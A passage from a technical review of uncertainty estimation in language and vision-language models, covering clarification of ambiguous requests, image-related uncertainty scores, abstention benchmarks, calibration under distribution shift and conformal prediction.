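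Newer models behave similarly without such an instruction. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer in the first turn. When they guessed, they favoured the best-known reading, such as the United States over the United Kingdom or a film over a radio programme. On the database tasks in *ABISS* (2026), models scored up to 18 percentage points lower than when they were given the intended meaning, and most of the loss came from conversations in which they never asked for clarification.

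*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined recorded conversations about a shared task and found that people rarely asked which object a phrase referred to. They preferred to guess, while language models sometimes asked. Answering an ambiguous request without asking for clarification is therefore not in itself evidence of a defect, especially when a mistake is easy to notice and correct.

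Training can change how often a model asks for clarification instead of answering, so this habit is weak evidence of what the model knows. Tang and colleagues describe two training methods from 2025. ACT teaches a model when to clarify over several turns of conversation. The other method, by Zhang, Knox and Choi, simulates how a conversation would continue after a clarifying question or an answer, and uses the simulated turns to train the model to choose between them.

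### Details that arrive one at a time

Users also supply missing facts without being asked, as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) imitated this by cutting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One conversation began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes as they melt.

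Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39 per cent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. As a control, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into one message as a list, which contained the same facts as the full conversation. The models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

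They ran every conversation ten times. The best runs scored only 16 per cent worse than with the complete instruction, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep that answer after receiving the missing facts. Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. Restating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, still short of the 93.0 per cent it reached with the complete instruction.

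The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the loss may be smaller now. The result still complicates the claim that a missing fact is a property of the request, because the errors that remained after the request was completed came from how the models had handled it while it was incomplete.

### What asking costs

Dutta and colleagues tested whether models should ask more questions. Their simulated user had a short list of preferences, such as which film was meant, and could reveal only those. The user corrected the model's wrong guesses and told it to use its best judgement when it asked about something irrelevant. The table shows GPT-5.4's results under three instructions, the third of which is a prompt the researchers refined by inspecting mistakes in 600 conversations.

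| Data and instruction | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no instruction | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| AmbigQA, ask when unclear | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 |
| AmbigQA, refined prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Charts, no instruction | 69.5% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| Charts, ask when unclear | 70.1% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
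| Charts, refined prompt | 69.3% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

On factual questions, telling the model to ask clarifying questions prevented most wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of the conversation and slightly reduced accuracy. The model split one issue into ever finer questions, or asked the user to confirm something it had already inferred. Asking had much smaller drawbacks on requests for charts, where the table's columns limit the possible readings.

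Guessing has worse consequences than the simulation suggests, because the simulated user notices every wrong assumption and corrects it in the next turn. A real user who asks about the snake may never have heard of the other film, and would then accept the wrong name.

A clarifying question also has to concern something that matters to the task. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents on complete and incomplete versions of the same task, and reports that more requests for clarification do not necessarily bring larger gains. Suppose one agent asks in 20 per cent of its runs, and complete information would raise its score by 30 points in those runs. Its overall score could then rise by at most 6 points. If another agent asks in 60 per cent of its runs, but the information would add only 5 points in those runs, its overall score could rise by at most 3.

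Some users cannot or will not answer clarifying questions. In the tests for *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, about 5 per cent of simulated replies were "I don't know", partly because the simulated user had instructions not to answer irrelevant questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes a simulated user who refuses to clarify. After a refusal, a system still needs a way to proceed. In *ABISS*, models often guessed even when the question could not be answered from the data.

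A system can avoid the exchange by answering every reading at once. Min and colleagues designed AmbigQA around this idea, since a list of answers with the matching questions gives the user a complete result immediately. Such a reply takes one sentence for the snake, but it works less well when several details are missing. In an example from Malaviya and colleagues, a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary leaves open three possible budgets, four kinds of activity and four kinds of travelling party, so covering every combination would take 48 itineraries. Dutta and colleagues did not test answers of this kind, and treat each listed reading as equivalent to a separate guess. That seems about right for 48 itineraries, but too harsh when the answer is only two short names.

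### Consequences for the four positions

The two-kinds view can accommodate both quantities, since it treats world ambiguity as the number of answers over which the true distribution is spread, and a reading the model has never learned as an epistemic error. Its best-known estimator, from Hou and colleagues, is more limited because its "aleatoric" term covers only the readings that the clarifying model can generate. Tang and colleagues also found that most existing ambiguity scores, unlike their own, performed close to chance at predicting whether a given model had several answers available.

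Researchers who list the sources of uncertainty separately usually put ambiguity under "input". The evidence supports splitting that category into the readings a question allows and the readings a model can find, because the two need different remedies. If a question could refer to either of two films the model has learned about, the user can say which one they meant, but a film missing from the model's training requires a search or more training.

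Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat ambiguity as epistemic whenever the system can resolve it. Their formula assumes that the model makes proper use of the reply, but in Laban and Hayashi's conversation tests, models missed much of the benefit even after receiving the missing facts.

Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study how systems notice missing information and ask for it. The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it supports that priority, because even a perfect estimate of ambiguity would change nothing if the model answered regardless. But their programme still needs to distinguish between the question and the model reading it, since training a model to ask questions cannot help it mention a film it has never heard of.

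### Separating ignorance from silence

When a model answers only "Scarlett Johansson", it may not know the other reading, or it may know it and leave it out. Sampling more answers won't necessarily show which. Kirsten and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, and it chose Stephen Hawking every time, so the entropy of its choices was zero. When they ended each new request with a list of the names already used and an instruction to avoid them, it produced 58 valid physicists in 100 rounds, which shows that it knew dozens of alternatives.

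A better experiment would give the same model three requests about the same question, each in a new conversation. The first would ask the question as a user would. The replies could be sorted as in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), by whether the model asked for clarification, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity. The second request would ask the model to list the possible readings, and the third would spell out each reading and ask for the answer to each. If a model gave only one name in response to the first request, its responses to the other two would help identify the cause.

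| Lists the second reading | Answers it when spelled out | Likely cause of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model lacks the knowledge |
| No | Yes | It has the fact but does not connect it with the question |
| Yes | No | It recognises the reading but lacks the answer |
| Yes | Yes | It leaves out a reading that it knows |

Clear questions would have to go through the same steps, because a model asked for several readings may invent some. Su and Cardie's results show that models readily find ambiguity when a prompt suggests it.

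The cleanest version of the experiment would control what the model has learned. Researchers could invent two films with the same title, then train one copy of a model on articles about both and another copy on articles about only one. CLAMBER already used invented entities to ensure that no model had encountered them before. After checking that each copy had learned its articles, the researchers would prompt both with the question of who voiced the snake. If both gave a single name equally often, missing information about the second film could not explain why the first copy didn't mention it. The researchers could then add to both prompts that the user would welcome a question. If only the first copy began to respond with a question about which film was meant, it could already recognize the second reading when it gave a single name.

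## What images add that text does not

An image can add uncertainty to a model's answer in several ways. If a driver sends a photo of a parking sign and asks "Can I park here?", glare may hide part of the sign, the question may not fit the photo, or the model may rely on patterns from its training and hardly use the photo. Researchers who defend the classic split between noise and missing knowledge expect to sort all of these sources into those two categories, as they do with text, while those who name each source separately expect images to need their own terms.

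### From the camera to the language model

Suppose the driver's phone takes a photo 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. In the photo, a small plate gives the parking hours in letters 40 pixels tall. The photo lacks anything outside the frame, behind a branch or in deep shadow, and no later step can restore it.

Software then shrinks the photo for the vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in several of the studies below, takes square images 336 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photo to that width leaves the letters about 3.4 pixels tall, too small to read. Cropping the photo to a square first would make them 4.5 pixels tall but cut away a quarter of the picture, possibly including the plate. Newer models often accept larger images and lose less detail at this step.

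The encoder divides the square into 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide, so the plate may share a patch with the pole and the wall behind it. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The encoder turns the patches into visual tokens, another module converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the model receives image and text as one sequence. An ordinary encoder produces one fixed list of numbers per patch, so a smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 reaches the language model without any explicit sign that it was hard to read. The language model may also give the visual tokens little weight.

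Text loses much less information than an image does when it is converted into input for the model. Splitting a prompt into tokens is normally reversible, so the model receives every character the driver typed.

The classic label depends on what counts as the input, as it did with the time of day that the driver left out. Doubt about the hours on the plate is epistemic if x is the photo on the phone, where they are legible, and aleatoric if x is the version 336 pixels wide. A developer can tell only from the epistemic label that a better encoder would help and that the driver doesn't need to take another photo.

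### Blurred photos and unclear references

Five sources of uncertainty come up repeatedly in work on vision-language models. The examples use the driver's situation.

| Source | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or partial image | Glare hides the hours on the sign | A new photo |
| Scene with several readings | An arrow seen from the side could point ahead or to the left | A photo from another angle |
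| Unclear referent | "What does the sign say?" when the photo shows two signs | Asking which sign |
| Contradiction between text and image | "When does the green sign allow parking?" when the only sign is red | Pointing out the mismatch |
| Language habits | Someone has painted a stop sign blue, but the model answers that it is red | Checking whether the image affected the answer |

Most of these have counterparts in text, such as a garbled message, an ambiguous sentence or a question with a false premise. But the combination of an image and a question can be unclear even when each is clear on its own, as with the two signs.

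*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether uncertainty scores respond to different sources of uncertainty. It uses VizWiz, a collection of photos that blind people took and asked questions about. Ten people answered each question, and annotators recorded likely reasons for disagreement. From these records, the researchers selected 150 poor images, 150 vague or subjective questions, 122 cases in which the problem lay in the combination of image and question, and 150 clear cases. The combination group contains 113 unclear referents and 9 cases of missing evidence, so it doesn't test contradictions between text and image.

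The table shows the AUROC of three scores for distinguishing each group from the clear cases. The probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that takes the model's internal activity as input.

| Score and model | Poor image | Vague question | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
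| Trained probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Problems in the combination of image and prompt were the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models tested. The margins of error are 0.04 to 0.07, so small gaps mean little, but the probe's drop from 0.90 to 0.54 is well outside them. A score can evidently work well on bad photos and fail when it is unclear which object the user means, which is a good reason to report results separately for each source of uncertainty. These results don't show that a score can identify the source, because the researchers compared each group only with clear cases.

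Refusals explain some of the success on bad photos. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71 per cent of the questions about poor images and 3 per cent of those about clear images, and its refusals differed in length from its ordinary answers. Answer length alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 on this group, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling-based score reached 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A refusal is itself a useful warning, so a system could act on it without calculating a score.

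The researchers also corrupted images. When they scattered random black and white dots over synthetic scenes of simple objects, 40.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers about attributes became wrong. Across three datasets and four models, uncertainty scores rose by more than sampling noise in 117 of 168 tests with altered images. But the size of the rise barely distinguished the answers that had become wrong from those that had not, with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score for the corrupted image alone did somewhat better, at 0.69.

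Uncertainty scores rose above sampling noise in only 16 of 40 tests where GPT-4o had rewritten questions to make them ambiguous when paired with the image. Nobody checked those rewrites, and many may have created little ambiguity. In a stricter test, the researchers edited questions about synthetic scenes so that several objects fitted the description. The share of cases in which uncertainty rose was 28 percentage points higher than after an edit that kept the answer the same. The two models in this test therefore did respond to ambiguity when a question was certain to fit more than one object.

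### Cannot see or does not know

A model may be uncertain about the driver's photo because it can't read the sign, or because it reads the sign correctly but never learned what the permit symbol means. The entropy of its answers can be the same in both cases. One way to investigate is to ask the same question without the image, and if the answers stay the same, the image contributed nothing to them.

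Removing the image still doesn't fully distinguish errors in perception from gaps in knowledge. A further check is to replace the photo with an accurate written description of the sign. If the model then answers correctly, it had trouble perceiving the image, but if it still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge or can't reason from it.

VAUQ, the method by Park and colleagues, hides part of the image instead of all of it. It relies on attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The procedure has five steps:

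1. The model answers with the whole image available. The program calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position and averages it over the answer.
2. The program adds up how much attention the answer's tokens gave to each image patch. It uses the middle and later layers of the network, because attention in the early layers often misses the relevant region.
3. It hides the patches with the most attention, for example the top 60 per cent, by blocking the model's attention to them.
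4. It calculates the entropy of the same answer again. The increase is the image-information score.
5. It subtracts a multiple of this increase from the original entropy.

With v for the image, t for the text, y for the answer and α for the weight of the image-information score, the result is

s = H(y | v, t) − α [H(y | v_masked, t) − H(y | v, t)]

A high s suggests that the answer is wrong. Suppose α is 0.6 and the entropies for four drivers' photos are as follows.

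| Situation | Entropy, whole image | Entropy, key patches hidden | Increase | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the sign | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.18 |
| It answers from habit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| It cannot read the sign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| It reads the sign but does not know the permit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Entropy alone can't distinguish the first two situations, but VAUQ can. VAUQ gives the last two the same score, so only the written description would show whether the model has trouble seeing the image or lacks the knowledge to answer.

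Park and colleagues tested the idea on ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one picture that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. They used 600 combinations of question, picture and answer. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Score | Expected picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Surprising picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Expected picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Surprising picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
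|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Image-information score | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| Both combined (VAUQ) | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

On the surprising pictures, entropy was no better than guessing. The models were often confident in an answer that fit the words of the question but not the picture. The image-information score worked better on these pictures, and adding entropy to it made it worse. The best α therefore depends on how often pictures are surprising, which a developer seldom knows in advance. Park and colleagues chose α on held-out examples, separately for each model and dataset, and the values ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. Performance dropped little when they reused settings from one dataset on another, in one case from 0.732 to 0.723.

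VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Because VAUQ doesn't generate extra answers, it took 0.73 seconds per question on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy. The AUROC also depended on which patches were hidden. On a dataset with the relevant region marked, hiding the patches with the most attention gave 0.778, close to the 0.786 from hiding the marked region. Removing the whole image gave 0.752, and hiding random parts gave 0.733.

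The method can still fail when a picture contains several prominent objects, since attention may miss the one that matters. A model can also attend to the right part of the picture and still answer incorrectly. When Wang and colleagues retested VAUQ on the VizWiz photos with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it beat plain entropy by only 0.01 to 0.02, well within the margin of error. However, they were testing whether it could detect unclear inputs rather than wrong answers, and everyday photos probably contradict common knowledge less often than ViLP's pictures. VAUQ's advantage may therefore be largest on unusual pictures.

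### Questions the picture cannot answer

Researchers often create unanswerable questions by editing answerable ones. UNK-VQA, which *Dr. No* (2026) uses as a test, changes a noun or attribute in the question, or pairs the question with a picture that doesn't match. Another test removes the correct answer from a list of options. To pass, a model has to answer the original question correctly and abstain on the altered one.

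Editing an image to make a question unanswerable can reveal that it is unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines a test that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the images identified the unanswerable items with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Offering "unanswerable" as an answer option is another hint. The paper's own test therefore uses unedited photos that lack the evidence needed to answer.

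Good results on unanswerable questions also mean little if a system refuses too often. *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems* (2026) turned ordinary image questions into 2,079 unanswerable ones. No system scored above 65 per cent on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

The most direct comparison between text and images comes from video. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) generated 1,404 pairs of clips showing physical events for *TRAPSBench*. In one clip of each pair, a single change, such as an object blocking the view, made the outcome impossible to determine. The best of 16 models scored 0.292 on a measure that requires both answering correctly when the outcome can be determined and abstaining when it can't. The models detected an impossibility stated in text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence.

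This suggests that missing information is harder for models to handle in images than in text. But the comparison may not be entirely fair, because a sentence can state an impossible condition outright, while a model has to infer a hidden object from what the video doesn't show.

The models' internal activity often indicated whether a clip was answerable. Simple classifiers using this activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable clips with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Pramono and colleagues also made a model abstain more or less often by shifting one layer's activity in a particular direction. Su and Cardie found a similar pattern in text, where models recognised ambiguous questions but answered them anyway. The weakness therefore isn't specific to images, though images may make it worse.

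### Changing the picture or changing the words

Resizing a photo slightly or tilting it should not change a model's answer, and neither should rephrasing the question. Liu, Wang and He (2025, *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*) compared how these two kinds of change affect GPT-4o. They took 1,000 images from each of two collections, VL-Checklist and CREPE. Each image came with two true and two false descriptions, and the model had to pick a true one.

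This design makes it possible to separate doubt between two right answers, which the researchers call aleatoric, from doubt between right and wrong ones, which they call epistemic. With P for the total probability of the true descriptions, the entropy is

H = H_epistemic + P × H_aleatoric

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to each of two true descriptions and 0.1 to each of two false ones. The true descriptions have a total probability P of 0.8 and are equally likely, so the aleatoric part is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 bits. The epistemic part, which treats the true descriptions as a single outcome with probability 0.8 and keeps the two false ones separate, is 0.92 bits. The total is 1.72 bits. A deployed system can compute only the total, because separating the parts requires the correct answers.

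The researchers then ran each question ten times, varying one feature of the prompt, and used the entropy of the averaged answers to predict mistakes. The table rows with 30 runs show the sum of the entropies from three kinds of change.

| What changed between runs | Runs | AUROC, VL-Checklist | AUROC, CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Wording | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
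| Order of descriptions | 10 | 0.784 | 0.630 |
| Labels of descriptions | 10 | 0.767 | 0.641 |
| Image size | 10 | 0.761 | 0.622 |
| Image rotation | 10 | 0.757 | 0.620 |
| Image noise | 10 | 0.754 | 0.625 |
| All three text changes | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| All three image changes | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

Every change helped more than repeating the same prompt, but changes to the text helped more than changes to the image. Combining both gave no further improvement. Liu and colleagues suggest that image changes helped less because developers had already made the model robust to them by altering images during training. The gap may also partly reflect how strongly the researchers altered each input, since the size of a small rotation is hard to compare with that of a new phrasing. In GPT-4o, both kinds of change shifted the measured uncertainty more when the model was less confident. This fits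 the idea that varying the form of a prompt mostly exposes answers that were already close to a tie.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of newer models, also found little advantage in altering images. It compared uncertainty estimation methods on twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using five sets of image questions. Which method detected errors best depended largely on answer length.

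| Method | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| The same with altered images and questions | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Ten answers with degrees of similarity | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The reasons have more to do with language than with images. Ten answers to a multiple-choice question fell into only about two groups by meaning, so semantic entropy had little to measure. In a long answer, a single uncertain word is weak evidence of whether the whole answer is correct. Asking the model about its own answer worked better in larger models, where the average AUROC rose from 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.75 at 26 billion or more.

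Altering the images and questions gave almost the same results as sampling ten ordinary answers. A method that contrasts answers to clean and noisy images did better than semantic entropy when both used five samples (0.71 against 0.68 overall), but only matched it with ten. These results suggest that methods built for text carry over to images fairly well. However, Seifi and colleagues did not run a matched comparison with text-only models, so it is unclear whether images make errors harder to detect.

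### A two-part score for images and text

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) provides the best evidence for keeping the classic split between two kinds of uncertainty. It measures each kind at a different place in the model and then combines the two measurements.

The aleatoric part comes from the encoder. An added module replaces the encoder's fixed lists of numbers for the image and the question with probability distributions. FUSE treats wider distributions as a sign of a more ambiguous input. The epistemic part comes from 50 sampled answers, represented as points in a space of meanings. It is higher when the points spread over a larger volume.

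Bayes' rule combines the two estimates. If the input suggests an uncertainty of m with variance σ², and the answers suggest e with variance ρ², the combined estimate is

(m/σ² + e/ρ²) / (1/σ² + 1/ρ²)

For example, if m is 2 with variance 1 and e is 4 with variance 1/3, the result is (2 + 12)/4 = 3.5, which is closer to e because the answers give the more precise estimate. FUSE then adds a multiple of the remaining standard deviation.

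Zhang and Carlone tested the method with LLaVA-1.5-13B on three sets of image questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input part alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| Answer part alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Both combined | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |

The combined score was the best on all three sets, beating the strongest rival method by 0.011 to 0.023. Adding the input term should not have helped if it contained nothing useful, so this result supports the claim that two terms, one for the input and one for the model, can work for images as well as text.

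On its own, though, the input part unexpectedly tended to be lower for wrong answers, as the wording term did in Yang and colleagues' object-size experiment. Reversing its scores would give 0.770 on OKVQA, higher than the full method. But Zhang and Carlone also report positive correlations of 0.304 to 0.515 between the input part and the error rate, which suggest the opposite, so the result needs checking.

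It is also unclear how the input part could have had much effect. LLaVA-1.5-13B represents each answer by 5,120 numbers, so with 50 answers, FUSE's formulas give a ρ² of about 0.000008. The input can shift the combined estimate noticeably only if σ² is similarly small, which would mean that the encoder predicts the spread of the answers almost perfectly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from other differences between the scores, such as the full method's correction for the weights it gives to individual answers.

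The labels depend on an assumption, as they do in Hou and colleagues' method. With r for the answer, z for the encoder's output and c for the meaning of the input, FUSE relies on

Var(r | z) = E_c Var(r | c) + Var_c E(r | c)

This is a standard identity, provided that z affects the answer only through c. Zhang and Carlone call the first term on the right epistemic and the second aleatoric. But answers can vary for a fixed meaning without any lack of knowledge. Asked "Who leaves a toilet like this?", the model answered "man", "vandal", "germs", "someone" and "dog". FUSE gave this a high uncertainty of 0.91, which was sensible, but much of the spread arose because no photo could settle the question. The encoder's part can also mislead. The added module may produce a wide distribution for a sharp photo of something rare in its training data, and uncertainty due to missing knowledge would then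 be labeled aleatoric.

FUSE also misses confident errors. One photo shows an aircraft that Zhang and Carlone identify as a Junkers Ju 52/3m from 1930. The model dated it to 1940, and FUSE gave that answer an uncertainty of only 0.03. A sharper photo would not have helped if the model had never learned the date.

Their experiments test how well the combined score predicts errors, but not whether each part measures what it is supposed to measure. A direct test would be to blur the same photos step by step while keeping the questions and the model fixed. The input part should rise with the blur. For sharp photos of obscure aircraft, the input part should stay low and only the answer part should be high.

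## Whether uncertainty can be measured without a fixed range of inputs

Researchers check uncertainty estimates on test questions, and the results apply to later use only if later requests resemble those questions. For a system that sorts parking signs, researchers can collect a representative sample of signs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such narrow systems with language models, which millions of people ask about many topics. People bring new subjects and tasks, ask about facts that changed after training, and ask questions that have no answer. A model may also rely on documents and tool results unlike any in the tests, and its provider may replace it without notice.

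### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose a model gets 5 per cent of common requests wrong and 30 per cent of rare ones. In testing, 80 per cent of requests were common, so the overall error rate was 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. If the mix later becomes half and half, the error rate rises to 17.5 per cent, even though the model and its accuracy on each type of request have not changed.

If the system reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer, it was perfectly calibrated in testing only because being 5 points underconfident on common requests offset being 20 points overconfident on rare ones. A system that reported 95 per cent for common requests and 70 per cent for rare ones would stay calibrated whatever the mix of common and rare requests.

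| Share of rare requests | Accuracy | Overconfidence if it always reports 90% | Overconfidence if it reports 95% or 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 100% | 70% | 20 points | 0 |

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial models, which were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Overconfidence will therefore tend to grow if users start asking harder questions, even if the model stays the same.

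Training a model to report better confidence improves calibration in new settings but does not make it perfect. *CALIBER* (2026) trained confidence estimates on mathematics problems and tested them on science and trivia questions, where they were better calibrated than those of rival methods but still deviated from the true accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its method on some languages and tested it on others, with a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. However, one variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between areas of mathematics, so a good result on familiar data does not reliably show which method will stay calibrated on new data.

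### Answer sets with a promised hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and promises that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. A developer collects calibration questions with known answers, for example 99 of them.
2. For each question, the program subtracts the probability that the model gave the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
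3. The program sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as its threshold.
4. For a new question, it returns every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the sets will be larger. But the 100 questions must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

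A change in the mix of requests violates this condition. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95 per cent of common requests and 70 per cent of rare ones. If 80 per cent of requests are common in the original mix, the hit rate is 90 per cent. It falls to 82.5 per cent if common and rare requests become equally frequent.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured such losses on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They set the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Each of the 16 models fell well below the 90 per cent target on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half. These were older open models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, but the counting argument fails in the same way for newer ones.

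### What the repairs assume

One fix is to weight each calibration question by the frequency of its type in current use divided by its frequency in the calibration set. In the example, common requests get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and rare ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With 80 common and 20 rare questions, each group then has a total weight of 50, so the program can set the right threshold for the new mix. The estimate becomes less precise, because the 100 weighted questions give only about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

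This repair assumes that the developer knows how often each type of request now occurs and that the right answers to each type have not changed. It also cannot help with a type of request that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to weight.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a request belongs to, so the new mix of groups doesn't have to be known. The guarantee depends on that classifier being well calibrated. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, ordinary conformal prediction also came close to its target on average, but its results varied more from one mix to another.

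Open-ended prompts don't come in ready-made groups, and there are too many possible ones to estimate the frequency of each. Lin, Li and colleagues therefore use a small model to turn every prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then train a classifier on these embeddings to distinguish calibration prompts from a batch of new ones. If the classifier gives a calibration prompt a probability p of being new, that prompt's weight is p/(1 − p), adjusted for the sizes of the two collections.

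The weighted method also has trouble with very unusual prompts. As a precaution, it treats the new prompt as if it had an infinitely bad score. If 99 calibration prompts each have a weight of 1 and the new prompt has a weight of 1,000, the infinite score has 91 per cent of the total weight. The threshold then becomes infinite and the set includes every option, which meets the guarantee but is useless. Lin, Li and colleagues replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. This raised the median hit rate for every model, most where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short, and enlarged the sets only moderately.

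The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. The hit rate can fall below 90 per cent by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the new subject, and nobody can measure that without correct answers from that subject. The method also needs a batch of new prompts before it can set a threshold.

### Far from the training data

Distance from the training data is harder to use as a warning sign when a model is trained on much of the web. For a network trained on photos of cats and dogs, a bird is clearly outside the training data, though Beigi and colleagues note that the network may still confidently call it a cat. In a web-trained model, almost every topic appears somewhere in the training text, but most long prompts have never appeared there word for word. A prompt can therefore be familiar in its subject but new in its wording or in the reasoning it requires. Outsiders also often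 can't inspect the training text.

Without a fixed range of inputs, researchers use indirect measures of uncertainty. The embedding classifier measures how far new prompts are from the calibration set, which may be very different from the training data. Ensembles measure disagreement between models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single model by calculating how much an answer's probability would change if the weights changed slightly. The paper interprets a fall in this estimate during reasoning as a sign that the model is getting closer to outputs from its training. In tests on five small models, the estimate was slightly worse at predicting which answers were correct than scores based only on token probabilities.

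Even a perfect measure of an input's distance from the training data would miss some errors and flag some correct answers. A model may answer a very common question, such as "Can I park here?", incorrectly if the city changed its parking rules last month. A sum of two random 20-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in training, yet a model that has learned to add can get it right.

### Facts that change after training

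Suppose a model gives a 0.95 probability that parking is forbidden on a street, which was true when the model was trained. The city then lifts the ban. The entropy of the answer stays at 0.286 bits because the model and the prompt are the same, but the log loss rises from 0.07 to 4.32 bits. A score calculated from the model and the prompt alone cannot show that the rule has changed. At best, it can indicate that parking rules are liable to change.

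In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty scores can identify questions whose answers change over time. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 factual questions in seven languages, labelled by whether the answer stays the same. They calculated two common uncertainty scores for 11 open models on 400 questions, half of them with stable answers. The correlation between uncertainty and having a changeable answer was only 0.17 to 0.35.

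Asking a model directly whether the answer could change worked better. GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.807 and the best open model 0.875, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose reached 0.906. But knowing that an answer can change doesn't show whether it has. On six established question sets, the classifier's output alone had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 for predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, which is no better than guessing. One reason may be that few of those questions had changeable answers.

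Looking up the answer is the obvious remedy. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with and without a passage known to be relevant.

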